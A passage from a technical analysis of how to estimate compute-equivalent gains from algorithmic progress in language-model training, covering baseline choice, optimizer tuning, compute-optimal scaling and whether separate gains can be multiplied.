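GPT-3 was also far from compute-optimal, with fewer than two tokens per parameter. According to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the best split between model size and data would have reached GPT-3's loss with about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP. By the same formula, GPT-J was close to its best split. If the test scores follow the loss, the bound drops from 20 to about 7. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that many of their pairs have this problem. A poor split in the smaller model can bias the estimate in the other direction.

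Published model families come in only a few sizes, which makes the bounds coarse. Google trained its PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on the same amount of text. An improvement with a true gain of 20 would make the smallest model outperform the middle one but not the largest, so comparing it with the middle model would show only that the gain is above 8. When an improved model performs slightly worse than a larger one, Davidson and colleagues use the ratio of the two models' compute as a rough estimate of the gain.

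If several pairs are available for the same test, the estimate is generally the highest ratio. Each ratio is a lower bound, so the highest is the most informative. But test scores are noisy, so taking the maximum also favours pairs in which the smaller model scored well by chance.

### Inverting a fitted baseline curve

When the older method has results for at least three model sizes, and a simple curve fits them well, Davidson and colleagues replace the bound with an estimate. They fit performance as a function of compute, P = f(C), for the older method. If the improved model scores P* with compute C, the fitted curve gives the compute at which the older method would score P*, and the gain is

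G = f⁻¹(P*) / C

This needs only one improved model and can give values between the sizes in the family, but it depends heavily on the slope of the fit. If a score rises by m points for every tenfold increase in compute, an improvement of ΔP points converts to a gain of 10^(ΔP/m), so a small m makes the exponent very large.

Davidson and colleagues' main example is Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers cleaned to preserve their mathematical notation. On MATH, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so the gain is above 67. The fitted line gives an estimate of 1,700, which rises to 1.2 million when Minerva generates many answers and submits the most common one. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates "implausibly high" and suspect that a straight line is the wrong shape. Even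 the estimate of 1,700 implies that matching Minerva would take a PaLM trained with at least 25 times the compute of the largest one that exists.

The method works better where the older models cover the relevant range. On GSM8k, a set of easier word problems, the line gives a gain of 5. This is consistent with the comparison between pairs of models. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below the largest PaLM, which used about nine times the compute, so that pair implies a gain below about 9.

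Fitting a line to only two models is even riskier. Davidson and colleagues did this for several techniques, including LATS, a program that makes a language model search through many possible courses of action. LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier program on a question-answering test. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is 15 points for a tenfold increase in compute, so the gain from LATS is 10^(39/15), or about 400, which they call very uncertain. If the true difference between the two GPT models were 13 points, the gain would be 1,000, and at 17 points it would be about 200. The tenfold compute ratio is also an outside estimate, because OpenAI hasn't published the figures.

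### Fitting a frontier to each recipe

The most demanding method is to train both recipes at many sizes and fit a scaling curve to each. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the LSTM and the Transformer. They fitted each curve to the recipe's frontier, the lowest loss any of its runs had reached at each level of compute, including losses read partway through a run. Fitting a curve to many runs reduces the influence of any unlucky one, and the two curves show how the gain changes with scale.

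The estimated gain depends noticeably on whether it comes from fitted curves or individual runs. At a total loss of 5.3, the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9 using the fitted curves and 5.9 using individual training curves. Its gain over the "retro" version with older components is 1.33 using the fitted curves and 2.7 using individual ones. Because the fit raises one gain by a third and halves the other, no general correction would convert one kind of estimate into the other.

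Gundlach and colleagues don't explain the gap. One likely cause is model size. An individual comparison uses a single size for each recipe, which may suit one recipe better than the other at the chosen loss. The frontier uses the best size for each.

The learning rate may also contribute. Because the runs lasted for twice the usual number of tokens per parameter, many of the frontier points probably come from near the middle of a run. The modern Transformer lowered its learning rate along a cosine curve to 10% of the peak, while the retro version used the older inverse-square-root schedule. By the usual formulas, the modern recipe is still at about 63% of its peak rate halfway through a run and the retro one at about 45%, but by the end the modern recipe is at 10% and the retro one at 32%. A frontier made of midway points would therefore put the modern recipe at a disadvantage it wouldn't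 have in finished runs. The LSTM and the modern Transformer shared a schedule, so more of the bias should cancel in that comparison.

A frontier fit also depends on every choice made for the individual runs. If one recipe has poorly tuned settings at large sizes, its curve will look too flat. The assumed irreducible loss appears to matter less. Gundlach and colleagues refitted the curves with values from 1.6 to 2.2 and found relatively little effect on the exponents.

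### How small errors in loss grow

Every method that compares losses has to convert them into compute, and the conversion magnifies errors. If two recipes differ in reducible loss by a factor r, and the curve used for the conversion has exponent a, then

G = r^(1/a), so log G = (log r) / a

An error in log r is divided by a as well. With an exponent of 0.067, it grows about fifteenfold.

| Scaling exponent | Fitted to | Gain from a 1% difference in reducible loss | Difference in reducible loss behind a gain of 1.2 |
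|---|---|---|---|
| 0.067 | Gundlach's LSTM | 1.16 | 1.2% |
| 0.093 | Gundlach's Transformer | 1.11 | 1.7% |
| 0.154 | Hoffmann's Transformer | 1.07 | 2.8% |

Differences of this size can arise by chance. A run's random seed sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training text, so two runs that differ only in their seeds end with slightly different losses. Suppose the reducible loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5%. With one run of each recipe and an exponent of 0.093, the 95% interval on the gain extends by a factor of 1.16 in each direction. A measured gain of 1.17 would then have an interval from 1.01 to 1.36. Ten runs of each recipe would narrow the interval to about 5% either way. With an exponent of 0.067, the same precision would take about twice as many runs.

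Many reported gains are small enough for this to matter. When Gundlach and colleagues tested single components on a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, switching to SwiGLU, a newer activation function, gave a gain of 1.17, and replacing one kind of normalization with a simpler one gave 1.09. At an exponent of 0.093, a gain of 1.09 corresponds to a difference of only 0.8% in reducible loss, or about 0.03 in the loss itself. Rounding alone can hide an effect like that. The coefficients that Gundlach and colleagues publish for the modern and retro Transformers, with exponents rounded to three decimal places, give a gain of about 1.0 at the threshold where the unrounded fits give 1.33.

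Sanderson and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error bars, but their FlashAttention runs give a rough idea of the noise. FlashAttention changes how the chip carries out the attention calculation but not the mathematics, so the loss should match the baseline's apart from rounding and chance. The loss was 0.005 lower in the compact model and 0.010 lower in the full one, and the compact model's estimated gain was 1.06. Two comparisons are very limited evidence, but they suggest that the experiment is precise enough to distinguish a gain of 1.8 from no gain, though not to rank layer normalization (1.84) against RoPE (1.87).

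Repeating runs doesn't remove errors that all of them share, such as a badly chosen learning rate or a wrong estimate of the irreducible loss. A realistic error bar on the gain would combine the variation between seeds with the variation from changing those choices. It would be symmetric in the logarithm of the gain, because an error in loss multiplies or divides the gain by some factor.

### What counts as compute

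FlashAttention has a gain of about one when measured in FLOP, yet it cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' compact model from 106 to 83 minutes and that of the full model from 484 to 320, making the runs about 1.3 and 1.5 times as fast. This counts as a gain if compute is measured in chip time, which matters to someone paying for chips by the hour, but not if it is measured in FLOP. Either measure is defensible, but gains in chip time and gains in FLOP shouldn't be combined in one total.

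Different quantities are easy to mix up when the gain comes from published figures. In their review of earlier work, Sanderson and colleagues derive a gain of about 11 from the chip-hours used to train two language models, 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3 and 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. The models used different chips, so the ratio of chip-hours is not a ratio of FLOP, and it includes every other difference between the two training recipes. Sanderson and colleagues note these confounders. For sparse attention, they multiply a twofold difference in model size by the ratio of the times per training step, 1.33 to 0.55, and get 4.8. This appears to count the size twice, because a larger model already takes longer per step, and the times alone give a gain of 2.4.

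Studies also count FLOP differently. Sanderson and colleagues take compute as proportional to active parameters times training steps, which doesn't count the operations saved by sparse attention because those savings occur inside the attention calculation. Gundlach and colleagues instead used a profiler to measure the operations actually performed on one batch of text, then scaled the result up to the whole run.

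For improvements added after the main training run, Davidson and colleagues leave fine-tuning compute out of the gain and list it separately. Including it would make no difference for Toolformer, whose fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the original training compute. Minerva's used about 10%, and including it would lower the bound on MATH from 67 to about 61. They also leave out human labour. One method of training a model to check mathematical solutions needed almost no extra compute, but people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take over a thousand hours even at five seconds each.

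The compute for running the finished model can be far larger, and Davidson and colleagues list this separately too. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, generates many candidate programs for each problem and selects a few to submit. A version with about 300 million parameters and a million candidates beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand candidates. The larger model had used about 100 times as much training compute, so the gain is above 100. But the smaller model needs roughly 33 times as much compute per problem. If a candidate program is about 500 tokens long, this extra compute would cancel out the compute saved in training after about 235,000 problems.

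## Which version of the older method should be the baseline?

Running an older method with a thousand times its original compute requires changing it. The model has to be larger and train on more data, and settings that suited the small version may not suit the large one. Anyone estimating a gain has to decide which of these changes still count as the old method, and that decision can change the estimate severalfold.

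### What may change when the old method is scaled up

Hernandez and Brown faced this problem when they estimated how much more the largest AI experiments of 2018 got out of their compute than those of 2012. They imagined scaling up the 2012 models until they were as capable as the 2018 ones. They allowed the scaled-up models more compute, the extra parameters that come with it, enough extra data to prevent overfitting (memorizing the training examples and doing worse on new ones), and "some tuning, but nothing more clever than that".

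They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but nobody can observe that. One could imitate it by having capable physicists and mathematicians who don't know modern machine learning work on the same problems without access to recent results, but this would be very expensive. The elite team would also be a stronger baseline, because anything it invented would count as part of the old method, so the gain would be smaller.

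The rule is vague about what counts as "some tuning." Adjusting the learning rate clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether better initialization of the network does. Hernandez and Brown's own experiment contains both kinds of change. Their main result is that the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They trained a re-implementation of AlexNet that, as they understood it, had better initialization than the original, which makes the old method look better and the gain smaller.

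Hernandez and Brown kept AlexNet's original learning-rate schedule, which cut the rate tenfold every 30 passes through the data. For the newer models, they replaced these cuts with a smooth decline, because many of those models had been reaching AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st pass, just after the first cut. The smooth schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. They still consider their 44-fold estimate conservative, partly because researchers usually tune newer models for final accuracy rather than for reaching AlexNet's level quickly.

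The baseline's model size also affects the measured gain. Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, an image classifier newer than AlexNet, to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy, and it reached that accuracy with 2.1 times less compute. If ResNet were the older method in a comparison at that accuracy, using its published size instead of the smaller one would roughly double the gain.

### The method as people used it, or as well as it runs today

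A period baseline is the older training recipe with the settings and rules of thumb people used when it was current. Comparing against it shows how much training practice as a whole has improved, so it suits estimates of a field's total progress. A modernized baseline keeps one old component, such as the LSTM architecture, and uses current methods for everything else. A developer choosing between two architectures needs this version because it shows how much replacing that component is worth.

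At a single level of performance, the two are related by

C_period / C_new = (C_period / C_modernized) × (C_modernized / C_new)

The gain over the period baseline is therefore the gain over the modernized baseline multiplied by the gain from modernizing. A study that attributes the whole gain over the period baseline to the new component includes the gain from modernizing in that component's contribution.

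The LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained mixes older and newer choices. They describe the architecture as a generic one that would have been available in 2012, and they left out later variants such as the Mogrifier and the xLSTM. Most of the settings come from the 2017 recipe, but the tokenizer is GPT-2's, the learning rates are newly tuned, and there is no dropout.

Removing dropout lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, so the reducible loss fell from 4.6 to 4.0. With the LSTM's scaling exponent of 0.067, the compute-equivalent gain is (4.6/4.0)^(1/0.067), or about eight. This is rough because both losses are above the range in which Gundlach and colleagues fitted the curve. If the same gain held at 10¹⁷ FLOP, the Transformer's gain of 37 over the modernized LSTM would become about 300 over the 2017 recipe.

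But the figure of 300 would rest on an odd comparison. In 2017, researchers typically trained LSTMs for many passes over small collections of text, so overfitting was a serious risk and dropout helped prevent it. The experiment uses enough web text that overfitting is minimal. A researcher in 2017 with that much text could have found in a few training runs that dropout made the model worse. Removing it counts as "some tuning", but inventing the xLSTM would not.

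### Chain-of-thought prompting and an undertrained baseline

A baseline can also be weak because its larger models made poor use of their compute. Davidson and colleagues first estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting with Google's PaLM models. On two sets of mathematical word problems, GSM8k and MAWPS, the prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter model's results more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did. They put the gain at about nine, the ratio of the two models' training compute. On a task of joining letters from different words, it helped the 8-billion-parameter model more than scaling up to the largest model did, which puts the gain above 67. Improvements on several other benchmarks were smaller.

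Google trained the models on 780 billion tokens, which is only about 1.4 tokens per parameter for the largest model. Davidson and colleagues point out that this low ratio inflates the gain.

We can estimate how much this matters with the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. With the best split between model size and data, it would take about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP to match the loss of the largest PaLM and about 2.2 × 10²³ to match that of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The ratio is 3.2, compared with 8.7 for the compute Google used. If scores on the word problems follow the loss, the estimate of nine drops to about three.

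Davidson and colleagues expected the models in a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues to be less undertrained, so they used its results to make a second estimate. For each of eight benchmarks, they plotted the scores of the 52-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models without the prompt against the logarithm of model size, and drew a line through the two points. They then inverted the line, as they had for Minerva, to get the gain at 52 billion parameters, assuming both models were trained on the same amount of text.

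| Benchmark | Gain from chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7 |
| ARC (challenge) | 1.5 |
| ARC (easy) | 1.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.4 |
| LogiQA | 1.3 |
| MMLU | 1.2 |
| Aqua | 0.05 |

The last value is meaningless, as Davidson and colleagues say. On Aqua, a set of algebra problems, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the line slopes downwards. Any improvement from the prompt then corresponds to a smaller model on the line, and the formula gives a gain below one even though the prompt raised the larger model's score by more than ten points.

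The other seven gains range from 1.2 to 2, but better training explains only part of the drop from nine. Most of the new benchmarks involve less mathematics and symbol manipulation, where step-by-step reasoning helps most. Correcting PaLM's split between model size and data lowers the gain only from nine to about three, so the choice of tasks probably explains much of the rest of the drop.

If a paper reports several versions of the older method, Davidson and colleagues use the best one as the baseline, which gives the lowest gain. That isn't always possible. In one experiment they reviewed, models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the models trained further on the correct ones. The gain is above 22, but the baseline had no fine-tuning for programming. A related experiment suggests how much a stronger baseline would matter. A model solved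 7.5% of its test problems without fine-tuning, 21.5% after fine-tuning on unchecked solutions, and 38.2% after fine-tuning on checked ones. Almost half of the 30.7-point improvement therefore came without checking.

### Optimizers and the tuning of the baseline

Optimizers are a good test of how much tuning matters, because changing the optimizer leaves the architecture and data unchanged. AdamW has long been the usual choice for language models. It keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient (how the loss responds to a small change in that parameter) and of the gradient's square, and uses them to set each parameter's step separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each matrix of parameters as a unit and orthogonalizes its update so that a few directions don't dominate it.

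*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu et al., 2025) reports that Muon is about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW when both train compute-optimally. Moonshot AI, which released the work, says that Muon matched a strong AdamW baseline with about 52% of the training compute, a gain of 1.9.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found much smaller gains after tuning AdamW and ten other optimizers equally thoroughly. The researchers trained Llama-style models with about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of text. For six combinations of model size and data, with models of up to about 520 million parameters, they changed one setting at a time, kept the best value, and repeated the process until no single change helped. They extrapolated the settings for the largest model from those of the smaller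 models.

Against this baseline, no optimizer had a gain above 1.4. Optimizers that adjust each parameter separately, as AdamW does, averaged less than 1.2. Those that work on whole matrices, including Muon, reached about 1.3 on models below 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 on the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on eight times the optimal amount of text.

These gains are ratios of the number of tokens needed to reach the same loss. They leave out the extra computation in each step, which a good implementation of a matrix-based optimizer can keep below 10%. This overhead hardly matters at a gain of 1.3, but at 1.1 it could cancel most of the saving.

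A weak baseline explains many of the larger claims. Several papers compared their optimizers with a version of AdamW that used settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model of about 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made that baseline up to twice as fast. A new optimizer no better than a tuned AdamW could therefore have appeared twice as fast. Copying settings from one optimizer to another doesn't make the comparison fair either. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls parameters towards zero, is about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

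It is less certain why Muon's gain was twofold in one study and at most 1.4 in the other. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* doesn't list Liu and colleagues among the users of the GPT-3 settings, but it cites their paper as an example of using the same learning rate and weight decay for different optimizers. Liu and colleagues also tested only the compute-optimal amount of text, whereas the gain of 1.1 was measured with eight times as much. Muon was the best optimizer at the lower ratios of data to parameters, but two other matrix-based optimizers, Kron and Soap, did better at the highest.

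Evidence from larger models is more favourable to Muon but harder to express as a gain. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One has 3 billion active parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens; the other has 8 billion and was trained on 1 trillion. Each run used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 35 times the largest run in the retuned comparison. Muon matched or beat AdamW on downstream tests at the usual batch size (the amount of text processed before each update), and it continued to improve with larger batches while AdamW did not.

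Developers have also adopted Muon. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used machine-learning library, lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon, and Kimi K2 as trained with a variant of it. It also cites results in which Muon was 25% to 35% faster than AdamW. This adoption suggests that Muon's advantage holds at scale, but the advantage need not be in FLOP, because Muon also saves memory by storing one running average per parameter where AdamW stores two.

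### Batch size and the case of SGD

Batch size complicates these comparisons because different optimizers work best at different batch sizes. A larger batch lets more chips work in parallel and shortens the run, but the compute for a given amount of text stays the same. If both optimizers use a large batch that suits only the newer one, part of the measured gain comes from running the older one inefficiently. That comparison is reasonable for someone who needs large batches to finish on time. But when the gain is measured in FLOP, each optimizer should use the batch size at which it needs the least compute.

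This choice can even change how optimizers rank. In another 2025 benchmark, Semenov and colleagues found that Mars and AdEMaMix, two variants of AdamW, did better than Muon. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* found that Muon did better than Mars, and attributes the disagreement largely to batch size. Semenov and colleagues used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens in their most thoroughly tuned experiments, while the other study used at least 400,000. Small batches make the gradients noisy, which favours optimizers designed to average out noise.

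Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is an older, simpler optimizer that moves every parameter in proportion to its gradient, often with momentum, a running average of recent steps. Researchers long considered it clearly worse than Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, for training Transformers. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) tested this with extensively tuned training runs, varying momentum, batch size and gradient clipping, which limits unusually large updates. They found that SGD with momentum can perform similarly to Adam if the batches are small and the settings are right.

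Gundlach and colleagues followed their advice when measuring the gain from AdamW over SGD. They used a momentum of 0.98, no weight decay and batches of 64 sequences, or about 8,000 tokens, and found a gain of 1.67. The two optimizers had similar scaling exponents. However, SGD was less stable, and they found it nearly impossible to scale a Transformer trained with it at batch sizes above 128 sequences.

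*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) compares SGD with Muon on a model of about 100 million parameters, with batches of about a million tokens, and finds that the loss falls faster with more data under Muon. The researchers tried seven learning rates, from 0.000125 to 0.008, for each amount of data. But SGD's steps depend on the size of the raw gradient, so a range that suits Muon may not include the best rate for SGD. The batch was also more than a hundred times the size of the one Gundlach and colleagues used. Muon's steeper curve may therefore be partly due to testing SGD outside its best conditions.

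SGD also shows how a period baseline differs from a modernized one when the old method hasn't changed. The settings that make SGD competitive were always available, but researchers didn't know to use them. AdamW would show a large gain over a period baseline, which would include the poor settings, but a gain of 1.67 or less over a modernized one at small batch sizes.

### The split between parameters and data

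For a Transformer from 2020 or 2021, a period baseline might include Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, which later work showed to favour models that were too large. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute this rule wastes. In its version for total compute C, the numbers of parameters and tokens are

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73  and  D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27

Hoffmann's formula gives the loss L of a model with that N and D. It also gives the compute with which the best split would reach the same loss, about 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5. Dividing C by this amount gives the multiplier for switching from Kaplan's rule to the best split:

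M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

The first term in the brackets is the loss due to limited model size and the second is the loss due to limited data. C is the budget of the run that follows Kaplan's rule, so M is a gain anchored at the older run.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters by Kaplan's rule | Tokens by Kaplan's rule | M(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million | 6.2 billion | 1.01 |
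| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 139 billion | 18 |

The two rules nearly agree at 10¹⁹ FLOP and then diverge because, under Kaplan's rule, most additional compute goes into a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues also offer a simpler approximation for large budgets, 6.13 × 10⁻¹² · C^0.508, but it gives only 9.5 at 10²⁴ FLOP because it omits the term for model size. That term is only about 9% of the reducible loss at that budget, but the formula raises the loss to a power of 6.5, so omitting the term nearly halves the result.

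Whether to include Kaplan's rule in the baseline depends on whether developers followed it. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this is unclear for many models. Three well-known models from the period were trained on far more data per parameter than the rule recommends. The table compares M(C) at each model's budget with the waste that Hoffmann's formula implies for the model's actual size and data.

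| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Waste if it had followed Kaplan's rule | Waste with its actual split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 11 | 3 |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 13 | 4 |
| PaLM 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 26 | 3.6 |

For a baseline meant to represent the practice of the period, what developers did is a better guide than Kaplan's published rule. At PaLM's compute budget, the rule would have produced a model with over 2 trillion parameters trained on less than 200 billion tokens. The gain from dividing compute better between parameters and tokens is about 4 when measured against what developers did, and 26 when measured against the rule.

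The choice doesn't affect the total gain over the LSTM in Gundlach et al.'s calculation. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they attribute a factor of 352 to replacing LSTMs with Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule, and a factor of 3.7 to correcting the rule. They didn't train any models by Kaplan's rule, but took the curve of the retro Transformer, which uses the best split, and adjusted it by M(C). The two factors therefore multiply to the retro Transformer's gain over the LSTM, about 1,300. If M(C) were 2 instead of 3.7, the architecture's share would be about 650 and the total would be the same. The LSTM also has the best split, so it is a modernized baseline in this respect. A badly split LSTM would have made the total larger.

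### Equal tuning and its limits

Suppose that imperfect settings make the older recipe use w_old times the compute it would need with its best settings, and the newer one w_new times. Then

measured gain = true gain × w_old / w_new

With AdamW and the GPT-3 settings, w_old was as high as two. Researchers usually know their own method best and put the most effort into it, so w_old tends to exceed w_new and the measured gain is too large. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* cites a 2021 study by Schmidt and colleagues in which unequal tuning could account for most of the speedups claimed for new optimizers.

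The argument for giving both recipes the same tuning budget is that neither then has to be perfectly tuned. If both waste the same proportion of their compute, the errors cancel and the measured gain is correct.

However, the same number of trials doesn't guarantee the same amount of waste. Some methods have more settings than others or are more sensitive to them, and the newer method may start with better defaults. Gundlach and colleagues tuned learning rates the same way for the LSTM and the Transformer, but the Transformer's other settings benefited from years of work by the field. They found very little research on how to scale LSTMs. They could check their Transformer's exponent of 0.093 against another study, which had found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, but they had much less to compare their LSTM with.

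No one can prove that a baseline is fully tuned. A search over settings shows that a recipe can reach a certain loss, but not that it can't go lower. A search that changes one setting at a time can also miss an improvement that requires changing two together.

At 10¹⁷ FLOP, the Transformer's gain is 37 and the LSTM's total loss is 4.78. If better settings lowered the LSTM's whole curve without changing its slope, a drop of 0.24 in that loss, to 4.54, would reduce the gain to 10. Removing dropout lowered the loss by more than this, 0.6, although that test used a small model with a much higher loss. Eliminating the gain entirely would require a drop of 0.62.

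A study can also report how much the baseline was still improving when tuning stopped. With the LSTM's exponent, if the last round of tuning lowered the reducible loss by 0.1%, another round like it would reduce the gain by about 1.5%. If the last round lowered it by 3%, another would reduce the gain by more than a third.

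## Can gains measured against different baselines be multiplied?

Researchers usually estimate the gain from the oldest recipe to the newest by multiplying smaller gains instead of comparing the two directly. They measure these smaller gains either between recipes a few years apart or for separate components. Multiplying successive gains is exact if researchers measure them all at the same performance and each intermediate recipe is the same in both of its comparisons. Otherwise the product can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

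### Why the ratios cancel at one level of performance

Let A, B and D be three recipes, from oldest to newest, and let C_A, C_B and C_D be the compute each needs to reach a given loss. The gain of B over A is C_A/C_B, and the gain of D over B is C_B/C_D. Multiplying them gives

C_A/C_B × C_B/C_D = C_A/C_D

because C_B cancels. This holds for scaling curves of any shape and for any number of intermediate recipes.

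The NanoGPT speedrun is a long chain of this kind. Contestants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025, and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that lowered the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports 81.2 seconds. The successive speedups are 15, 1.29, 1.45, 1.02 and 1.17. Their product is about 33, which is also 45 minutes divided by 81.2 seconds.

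These ratios compare time, not FLOP, and Aster's step came from more efficient low-level code. They also apply only to a loss of 3.28. Gundlach notes in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the contest does not capture effects that depend on scale.

The cancellation fails if the two comparisons use different versions of B. Suppose A needs 300 units of compute and a well-tuned B needs 100, a gain of 3. In another study, D needs 75 units and a poorly tuned B needs 150, a gain of 2. The product is 6, but D's gain over A is 300/75, or 4.

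Multiplication also fails if the runs don't stop at the same performance. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a record run 8.11 times as fast as the reference program. But that run was first evaluated after 100 updates, when it scored 0.871 against a target of 0.816. It may have passed the target earlier, so 8.11 isn't the speedup at equal performance.

### Why they don't cancel at one compute budget

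Let f_AB(C) be the gain of B over A when A has a budget of C. B then matches A with C/f_AB(C), and D has to match B at this smaller budget. The gain of D over A is therefore

f_AD(C) = f_AB(C) × f_BD(C/f_AB(C))

Suppose A trains with 10²⁰ FLOP and B matches it with 10¹⁹, a gain of 10. D's gain over B is 4 when B uses 10²⁰ FLOP, but only 2 when B uses 10¹⁹. D therefore needs half of B's 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 5 × 10¹⁸, to match A, and the total gain is 20. Multiplying the two gains measured at 10²⁰ FLOP would give 40, but D trained with a fortieth of A's compute would do worse than A.

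If the budget belongs to the newest run instead, the calculation goes in the other direction. With G for gains anchored at the newer run,

G_AD(C) = G_BD(C) × G_AB(C × G_BD(C))

because B needs more compute than D, and A has to match B at that larger budget.

This affects the total published by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate a gain of 3,360 over the LSTM at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They multiply a gain of about 1,300 for replacing the LSTM with the retro Transformer by a gain of about 2.6 for later changes, and they treat the second gain as constant. Their fitted curves give a gain close to 1,300 only if 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the Transformer's budget rather than the LSTM's. The retro Transformer would need 2.6 times that budget to match the newest recipe trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and with that much compute its gain over the LSTM is about 1,800. The newest recipe's total gain at 1.3 × 10²²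 FLOP is therefore about 4,600. The published 3,360 is correct for the newest recipe at about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

### Components tested one at a time

Gains from separate ablations may not multiply even when measured at the same loss, because each test leaves the other components in place. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, reverted one component at a time, and measured the extra compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss that every variant reached.

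| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalization before each block | Normalization after each block | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Inverse-square-root schedule | under 1.05 |

The retro Transformer reverts all of these. Gundlach and colleagues count the two normalization changes as one component. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a gain of 3.55 for the modern Transformer over the retro one, but they measured 1.33. For the whole change from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts 21.7, but they measured 7.9.

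The LSTM comparison adds little independent evidence. The prediction of 21.7 is 3.55 times the measured gain of the retro Transformer over the LSTM, which is about 6. Since all the gains are for the same loss, 6 times the measured 1.33 has to give roughly 7.9. Both predictions are about 2.7 times too high because they contain the same error.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation by analogy with cars. A Model T engine might perform much worse in a modern car than in the original Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Testing old parts in a modern car one at a time would exaggerate the improvement from each newer part. Optimizers may be an example in machine learning, since Adam makes Transformers more efficient but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. Gundlach and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and haven't tested which components depend on one another.

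Moving the normalization back to its old position raises the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, while reverting everything raises it by a factor of only 1.33. If these measurements are right, the incompatibility is severe, because the other old components would have to offset much of that increase.

However, the single-component gains come from individual training runs, while the 1.33 comes from fitted curves. Individual runs give a joint gain of 2.7. With that figure, no single reversal reduces efficiency more than reverting everything does, and the prediction is too high by a factor of only 1.3. Some interaction probably remains, but the evidence for a large one is weak.

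When Gundlach and colleagues add up historical progress, they shrink the separate gains so that their product equals the measured joint gain. They scale the logarithm of each gain by the same factor, which means raising each gain to the power log 1.33 / log 3.55, or about 0.23. The gain of 1.87 becomes 1.15, and the gain of 1.44 becomes 1.09. This method assumes that interactions affect every component in proportion.

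### Removing components and adding them

A researcher can also test a component by adding it to the old recipe instead of removing it from the modern one. The two tests can give very different gains. In the examples below, X and Y are components, and every recipe reaches the same loss.

| | X and Y need each other | X and Y do the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Compute with neither | 4 | 4 |
| Compute with only one | 3 | 1.25 |
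| Compute with both | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from each, by removal | 3 | 1.25 |
| Gain from each, by addition | 1.33 | 3.2 |
| Product of removal gains | 9 | 1.56 |
| Product of addition gains | 1.78 | 10.24 |
| Joint gain | 4 | 4 |

Neither test gives the right product, but their errors are related. Removing X from the full recipe leaves Y alone, and so does adding Y to the old recipe. By the chain rule, the removal gain of X multiplied by the addition gain of Y is therefore the joint gain. The same is true with X and Y exchanged, so

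(product of removal gains) × (product of addition gains) = (joint gain)²

If the removal gains multiply to twice the joint gain, the addition gains multiply to half of it. In both examples, the geometric mean of a component's removal gain and addition gain is 2 for X and 2 for Y. The two components' means always multiply to the joint gain. With more than two components, the identity still applies however they are divided into two groups.

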